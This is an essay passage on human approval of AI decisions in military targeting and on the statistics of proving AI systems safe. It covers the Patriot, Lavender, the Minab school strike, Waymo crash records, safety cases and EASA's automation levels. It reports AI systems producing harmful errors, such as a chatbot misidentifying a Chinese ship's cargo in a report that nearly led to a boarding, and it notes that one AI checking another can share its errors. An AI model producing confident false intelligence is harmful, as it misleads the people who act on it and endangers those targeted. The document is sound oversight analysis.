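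During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Because established practice favoured the automated settings, the error could more easily lead to a launch.

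A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it has very little time. If the identification equipment has also failed, the crew may have nothing else to check the computer against. The crew can refuse to fire, but that could be fatal if the computer is right. The Patriot's software was much older than today's learned AI, so these accidents are better evidence of how approval works under pressure than of how reliable AI is.

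Rejecting the computer can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgement.

### Lavender in Gaza

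The Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to help identify suspected members of Hamas during the war in Gaza. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military disputed this in 2024, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

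Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues also think early reporting was probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point only in a footnote, so it doesn't settle the matter.

If they are right, the most important decision was to accept the list's error rate, and it came before any officer looked at a name. Suppose commanders accept a list of 1,000 people on which one name in ten is wrong. An officer who knows that 100 people don't belong on the list still can't tell which 100. Spending more time on each name would help only if the officer had other intelligence to check it against.

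### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States, put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. Other counts run as high as 175.

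The best-supported explanation is outdated data. According to a *New York Times* account of the military's investigation, summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026), the school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and officers at Central Command used old information to create the target coordinates. An American analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating that database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes these details from the *Los Angeles Times*.

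AI's role is less certain. The US military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

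Both accounts could be right. Maven apparently passed on a label that people had failed to correct, and nobody has publicly established that the AI itself malfunctioned. The AI may still have contributed, because an old database entry can look like a new finding once it appears on a list of recommended targets.

Press accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which the military used with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that it doesn't create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One (2026) likewise describes Claude as one part of the larger Maven system. None of these accounts shows that Claude picked out the school.

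The main thing the approving officers lacked was independent information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated data had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones. The newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and public sources showed a school at the site. Commanders could also have requested target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and it linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

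Lack of time is a weaker explanation here than it was for the Patriot crews. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Central Command had reviewed targets before the war began. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The US government has said little about the strike. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that President Donald Trump at first tried to blame Iran. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians", while Central Command declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by late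 September.

Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October. That day the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but even a conscientious officer could have approved the strike based on the information in the database. Human Rights Watch argues that the military broke the laws of war by not taking all feasible precautions, and rejects calling the strike a "blameless mistake".

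### Changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened its reviews of planned targets.

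These changes address the main weakness at Minab, because public information can contradict a military database. However, Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself, so a person has to act on its warnings. Officers may also start treating the lack of a warning as evidence that a target is safe to strike, which is a form of automation bias. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently and that commanders still decide on strikes.

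Officers also need to know when Maven's image recognition is weak. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The current system may well be better. The data don't explain Minab, where the known failure was a wrong label in a database, but they give officers a reason to be especially careful with images taken through cloud.

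### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026 a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to four unnamed people cited in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up as a standard intelligence report, which other parts of the military received.

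Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. The operation stopped after a closer look at the underlying intelligence revealed the chatbot's mistake. Schuler credits officials with finding it, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. In one source's judgement, the episode "almost started a war", but the boarding never took place.

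Human approval can work, and in this case it stopped the operation because somebody went back to the evidence instead of relying on the finished report. Before that, the report's familiar format had apparently made the chatbot's answer look like ordinary intelligence. Commanders who didn't know that a chatbot was involved could not have considered how chatbots fail. They also had time to check because a cargo ship moves slowly, and they would have had much less after a false warning of incoming missiles.

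Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from. One remedy would be to mark AI-written passages and attach the original evidence to every report. But CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

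The published accounts are incomplete, but they suggest where approval was weak in each case.

| Case | Time | Independent information | Authority to refuse | Knowledge of the system's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Very little | Little | Yes, but practice favoured the automated settings | Unclear |
| Lavender | Disputed | Disputed | Unclear | Reported error rate, but not which names were wrong |
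| Minab | Probably enough before the war | Available, but apparently not used | Yes | Some staff reportedly overconfident |
| Chinese ship | Enough | Used only after preparations had begun | Yes | Probably little, because the report looked conventional |

Officers usually had the authority to refuse, which is the easiest condition to write into a policy. More often than they lacked authority, they lacked independent information or had it and did not use it in time.

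### What experiments show about officers

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a military task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could change their answer after receiving a recommendation they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

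Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity with AI can make people overconfident in it.

That conclusion needs some caution because these rates include people who switched to a correct answer as well as those who switched to a wrong one. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, so taking advice was reasonable for many of them.

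Trained officers may behave differently. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong and the picture contained enough detail to show it, the cadets followed its advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for AI background, practice scores and other differences. (The study's headline figures are 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these appear to include trials in which the AI was right.)

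The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This suggests that future officers would use information about an AI's reliability if they had it, though such a description does not prove that the system works.

Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't show this because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook a danger when the AI gives no warning.

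The experiment differed from Minab mainly because participants could check the aircraft against a guide to its wings and tail. An officer can check a wrongly labelled building only with newer images or another source. Resistance to bad advice in the experiment therefore doesn't show that an officer would have rejected the school as a target.

### The military's case for AI

Armed forces want AI because it saves time and staff. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US officials also argue that they must not fall behind China or another adversary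 in using AI.

Faster analysis could make human approval a better check if commanders spent the saved time on checking, but they could also use it to strike more targets. If twenty people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each is responsible for a hundred times as many. Many of the 2,000 presumably passed information along without checking it, so the loss of human review would be smaller than that ratio suggests, but some of them may have noticed mistakes.

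AI can also correct human error. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that AI can quickly combine information from different sources, which may lead to better-informed decisions. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automated comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have saved the school at Minab, where people had left a database uncorrected for years. This is a good argument for using AI to challenge a target list, but a weaker one for using it to produce a longer list.

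### The dispute over fully autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over whether AI should ever attack without human approval. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that such weapons might be critical to national defence, but that the best models were not yet reliable enough to control them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the weapons more reliable.

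The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company sued.

Amodei's argument was about reliability, and Parnell's was mostly about who should decide. Anthropic knows its own model well, but that gives it no special authority over military policy, which an elected government has a strong claim to set. That claim doesn't make a model more reliable, however. The general reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues somewhat support Amodei's caution, although they covered office and customer service tasks, and models have improved since February.

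A ban on fully autonomous weapons would still allow a system like Maven, in which AI proposes targets and an officer approves them. If the officer can check a target only against the AI's own data, an error in that data can lead to a strike on the wrong target even with the officer's approval.

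## How much evidence would show that an AI is safe enough

If operators can't reliably catch an AI's dangerous errors, those errors have to be rare. The simplest way to find out how rare they are is to run the AI for a long time and count them. This works for some risks, such as injuries in city driving, but it would take hundreds of thousands of years for others, such as the failure of an airliner's flight controls.

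### The rule of three

If an AI has the same small chance *p* of failing in every mile, and failures are independent, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If an AI fails at an average rate of *p* per mile, its chance of completing *n* miles without a failure falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, because an AI with a higher rate would complete those miles without a failure less than one time in 20. By the same calculation, a thousand hours without a failure rules out only rates above about one failure in 333 hours.

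In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that its death rate is no higher, an AI would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

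One death along the way raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to pass harder tests:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
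| The AI's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row gives an AI that really is 20 percent better an 80 percent chance of passing.)

Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate than small ones. An AI that cut deaths by 5 percent would need to drive 215 billion miles to show that it is safer than people. One that cut them by 80 percent could show this in 580 million miles if there were no more than two deaths, and it would have an 87 percent chance of staying within that limit.

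The human benchmark also changes. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with no improvement. A higher human death rate reduces the evidence an AI needs, so against a rate of 1.4 it would need only about 214 million miles without a death.

### One failure in a billion hours

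Aviation sets a far higher standard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems on airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

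Engineers would have to run the system for about three billion hours without a failure, according to the rule of three. That is 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for a thousand machines running continuously.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

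Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers fix it, then extend the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1 percent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Because the common bugs appear first, the remaining ones are rare, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

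Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The other shortcut is redundancy. If three programs vote on every output and the system fails only when two are wrong together, engineers could test each program separately and multiply the failure probabilities, provided the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, probably in part because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle.

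Testing may not reveal that programs tend to fail together. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system is over 300 times more dangerous than the calculation suggests, yet a year of testing would probably show no joint failure.

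The same problem applies when one AI checks another. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted separate AI systems to write the code and the safeguards around it, much as companies keep developers and testers apart. That is sensible, but each system's error rate won't show how often the two fail together.

Extremely reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini note that US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this from running many copies for years. It is hard to establish such reliability before the software goes into service.

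*Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. When software cannot be fully verified, engineers rely partly on the quality of the design process. Littlewood and Strigini question how much assurance this provides. If a method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, and nobody knows anything else about it, their formula still gives it a one-in-12 chance of failing on the next.

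Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. This avoids the testing problem, but a proof covers only what the specification describes. Nobody can write an exact specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so correctly recognizing pedestrians, the most important property of a learned vision system, is the hardest to prove.

### What breaks the calculation

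The rule of three applies to ideal conditions. A researcher in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, says that such calculations assume "invariance of everything", so that all the evidence is relevant. He finds them useful because they expose claims that would be too optimistic even under those conditions.

Software updates are the most obvious change. Suppose a taxi company drives 30 million miles between updates and has no deaths. If each new version counts as a new system, the upper limit on its death rate is 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate in 2013. That limit is too harsh if the update changed only how the car signals, and too generous if it introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no known limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They also say that nobody has a convincing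 measure of how similar two programs are, or can therefore calculate how much of the old record still counts.

Conditions matter in the same way. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 1 percent of them in fog, it has driven only 2.75 million miles in fog. On that evidence alone, its death rate in fog could be 100 times the upper limit for its driving as a whole. A company that moves the fleet to a foggier city therefore can't assume that the overall limit still applies.

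A fleet's safety record is weaker evidence than its size suggests when one failure can affect many cars. Thousands of cars running the same software can meet the same problem at once, as in the power cut that stranded Waymo's taxis in San Francisco. The relevant exposure for such failures is how long the company has operated in each city, however many cars it has. A company that has spent four years in each of five cities without a citywide failure has 20 city-years of evidence. The upper limit is then 3/20, or 0.15 such failures per city per year, which could mean 15 a year once the company serves 100 cities.

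The operator's behaviour also affects test results. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, companies nearly always tested self-driving cars with trained drivers ready to take over, so the crash record described the car and driver together. If the AI makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100, there is a crash every million miles. If the AI improves to one error every 100,000 miles, but drivers then relax and catch only 90 out of 100, there is still one crash every million miles instead of one every 10 million.

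The National Academies note that the standard models of how engineers develop safety-critical systems poorly capture how people cause and prevent harm. A company could therefore have excellent evidence about how safe an AI is when its own test drivers supervise it, but very little about how safe the same AI is when customers do.

### Waymo's safety record

Driverless taxis avoid part of this problem because nobody in the car has to take over. They have also now driven far enough to produce meaningful crash statistics. On 24 September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. Waymo estimated that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It counted crashes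 regardless of who was at fault.

The 82 percent reduction corresponds to 841 fewer crashes. Waymo's cars had about 185, and human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The estimate for serious crashes depends on much smaller numbers. Waymo's figures to March, when it had driven about 220 million miles, show 47 fewer serious crashes, a 94 percent reduction. Its cars had about three, and human drivers would have had about 50. Allowing for chance in Waymo's three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent.

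The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers fewer miles, 56.7 million. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes into 11 types. They found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

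The best independent evidence is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), in which Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive.

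Insurance claims provide another check, since they don't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims that compared Waymo with human drivers in general and with drivers of the newest cars.

| Study | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
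| IIHS | 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Waymo | 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

These studies cover many of the same cars and miles, so they are closer to four analyses of one record than to four independent confirmations. Still, they use different outcomes and baselines, and Waymo performs much better than the baseline in all of them.

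### Objections to the comparison

Some critics say the human baseline is too easy to beat. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called the bar "way too low" in its headline about the IIHS study. Driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada, so an AI that halved the American death rate would only match Canada's. That is a good reason to demand more of driverless cars, but a poor reason to keep them off American roads, where such an AI would still be safer than the drivers it replaced.

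Waymo's safety record may also partly reflect its newer cars, since new cars with good brakes are safer than old ones whoever drives them. The insurance study addressed this by comparing Waymo with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

Results also vary by city. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that IIHS attributes the Austin figure to a small sample. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. San Francisco may also be harder for the AI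 to drive in, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Any comparison of crash rates depends on which crashes are counted. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 percent of human drivers' crashes and 25 percent of their injuries go unreported. If Waymo reports more of its minor crashes than people do, a simple comparison of reported crashes makes its cars look worse than they are. Researchers can correct for this, but then the result depends partly on their estimate of the missing crashes. Serious injuries are less likely to go unreported, so they are a better measure once there are enough of them to compare.

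*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven cars, without using mileage. It covers every company that reports to the federal regulator. Its results agree with Kusano and colleagues' finding that driverless cars have relatively few crashes at intersections and few that involve no other vehicle. However, the mix of crash types can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

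Waymo's injury figures may look better partly because many of its cars are empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Nobody inside an empty taxi can be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. But this can't explain most of the advantage, because Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, who are outside the car either way, and IIHS found fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds.

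Waymo has an interest in the result and took part in much of this research. It can point to peer review, its reports to the federal regulator, and the IIHS study, which Waymo said confirmed its earlier findings. IIHS president David Harkey said the results show that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but his institute thinks the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Outsiders could judge the evidence more easily if every company had to publish its mileage and crashes in the same form.

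The evidence on deaths is the weakest. Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even driving that far without a death would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have cited the rarity of catastrophic crashes as a limitation. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but an AI that has few ordinary crashes could still have an unusual fault that causes deaths.

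Crash counts in the news are even less informative. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by millions of miles of data, not by "a single viral video". He is right about rates, but a single incident can reveal a fault that could recur across the whole fleet, as when the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian it couldn't detect.

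### What the record doesn't cover

Waymo's record is strong evidence of safety in one operating domain. Its cars drive on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, with remote staff to help when they get stuck. Waymo compares them with human driving on surface streets, so the figures provide little evidence about safety on motorways. None of the five metropolitan areas has long, snowy winters. The record provides even less evidence about Tesla's driver-assistance system, which uses different sensors and relies on the driver to catch its mistakes.

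Waymo's record also doesn't show that learned AI is ready to control aircraft. At an average of 25 mph, 270 million miles take about 10.8 million hours, so Waymo's cars were in a crash with an injury about once every 58,000 hours. Aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours is a rate about 17,000 times lower. The comparison is loose, because many of those crashes were other people's fault and few were catastrophic. But it shows that cars can be far safer than human drivers while the evidence for their safety is still far below the level aviation requires.

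### A small safety case

Testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough, so engineers combine it with other evidence in a safety case. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the most general claim of a safety case for AI is that the system will do what it should within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in use. Engineers then divide this claim into smaller ones that they can support.

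A hospital might want an AI to sort head scans so that radiologists read suspected bleeds first. The radiologists would still read every scan. The hospital's main claim would be that the AI will not cause dangerous delays for adults scanned on its two current machines.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A radiologist reads every scan within an hour, flagged or not | Waiting times on 600 nights |
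| A delay of up to an hour in reading an unflagged scan does no serious harm | Medical studies and records of past patients |
| Radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before | Planted test cases, before and after the AI arrives |
| If the AI stops working, scans return to their order of arrival | Planned shutdowns |

The argument is that a radiologist will soon find any bleed the AI misses, so the hospital has to show that the queue never grows too long, rather than that the AI almost never misses a bleed. If no scan waited more than an hour on any of the 600 nights, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one night in 200 with a longer wait. The hospital has to decide whether that is good enough, but people can at least argue about a specific number.

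The table also lets critics challenge specific claims, for example by asking whether the 600 nights include a flu epidemic or whether the radiologists recognised the planted cases. The third claim is probably the weakest, given how often experienced readers missed cancers that an AI had left unmarked.

A safety case can fail because nobody thought to include a claim it depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want the steps of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the main claim must be true. At the hospital, this rule would have forced someone to write down the second claim, because reading every scan within an hour prevents dangerous delays only if an hour is soon enough. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that deductive steps can require more evidence, but they argue that the extra rigour would help companies introduce new technology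 by letting them build up assurance as they go, instead of treating it as a costly hurdle at the end.

Their later paper for a UK AI Safety Institute conference, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draws lessons from critical systems for AI. The conference was about safety frameworks for the most advanced models. It is harder to show that those models are safe than to show it for the hospital's AI, which takes one kind of input and works alongside a radiologist who reads every scan regardless.

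### Proof before use, or during it

The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, instead of leaving authorities to investigate after accidents. They suggest reviewing deployment plans much as ethics boards review research on people. They also note that AI for medical imaging is already common because a doctor remains responsible for the patient, whereas many safety-critical fields expect a system to be safe without anyone stepping in. By that standard, the claim that a doctor will check the AI's work needs its own evidence.

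Kalra and Paddock doubt that anyone can establish a driverless car's safety before the public uses it, even if simulations and other methods supplement test driving. They recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives. The two positions are compatible if proof is not due until "broad use" and a company expands slowly enough to collect it by then.

Littlewood and Strigini provide a formula that can guide how slowly to expand a system's use, because it shows that a clean record justifies a modest expansion much better than a huge one. For someone who knows nothing else about the system, the chance that it will drive another *t* miles without a failure, after *t*₀ miles without one, is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 10 million miles without a death, the chance of driving one million more without a death is 91 percent, but for 100 million more it is only 9 percent.

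In practice, companies start with some knowledge from simulation, track tests and the design itself. The researcher in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that this makes Kalra and Paddock's calculation unrealistic, because nobody would put a car on the road without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. He and his colleagues calculated how much a period of safe driving adds to that confidence. But he says strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on how much was justified at the start. A company that exaggerates its early evidence will therefore exaggerate its conclusion too.

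### Whether a general language model can have a safety case

A safety case needs a defined scope, but a general language model has no natural one because users can give it almost any task. Its developer can't say in advance what would count as a failure in each task. The National Academies think existing methods for software in safety systems may be adequate for some kinds of machine learning but not for generative AI. At least with current methods, the kind of safety case aviation expects seems impossible for a general model as a whole.

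Engineers have a better chance of showing that a particular system containing such a model is safe enough. One engineer quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described the approach as "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". For example, a language model might suggest valve settings for a chemical plant, while a simple conventional program checks each setting and blocks any that would take the pressure above a safe limit. The safety case can then assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and concentrate on the checker, which engineers can specify exactly and test thoroughly.

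The checker works if engineers can say in advance which actions are dangerous. It would stop an excessive pressure, but it wouldn't notice if the model recommended a permitted setting for the wrong valve or failed to mention a leak. For advice such as a diagnosis, there may be no simple rule that separates dangerous answers from safe ones. The operator then becomes the main safeguard, and the safety case needs evidence that real operators catch the model's errors under normal working conditions.

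Testing can still help when a task is narrow and the required failure rate is modest. To show that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10,000 questions, a hospital would need about 30,000 representative questions with no dangerous answers. If an expert takes five minutes to judge each one, that is 2,500 hours of work, which is expensive but possible. For one in a million, the judging would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person. Computers can generate the answers in a few days, so most of the cost is in checking them. Another AI could check them far more cheaply, but it might miss errors that it would also make itself.

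The test questions also have to resemble the ones people will really ask, and those change as users learn what the model can do. A new version of the model would need at least some of the tests again. An operator's organisation could keep the tested version for longer, as airlines and power plants do with other equipment, but it would then miss improvements that might make the model safer.

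## What regulators ask for before AI works beside operators

Before an AI goes into service, regulators often ask for more proof about the AI than about the person who is supposed to check it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has one of the most detailed schemes for describing that person's role.

### EASA's levels

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI into three levels, each with two parts.

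| Level | EASA's term | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assistance: augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Assistance: cognitive assistance | Supports a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Human-AI teaming: cooperation | Carries out tasks agreed in advance, to serve the user's goal | Directs, monitors and can step in |
| 2B | Human-AI teaming: collaboration | Works towards a shared goal and helps to redivide the work as things change | Shares decisions and can step in |
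| 3A | Advanced automation | Decides and acts | Can override |
| 3B | Advanced automation | Decides and acts | Cannot override |

At Level 2A, an AI might set the flaps and landing gear when the pilot asks for them. At Level 2B, it might detect a storm at the destination, give reasons for diverting to another airport, and offer to handle the radio while the pilot turns. EASA calls both levels teaming, but the pilot and the AI adjust to each other only at Level 2B.

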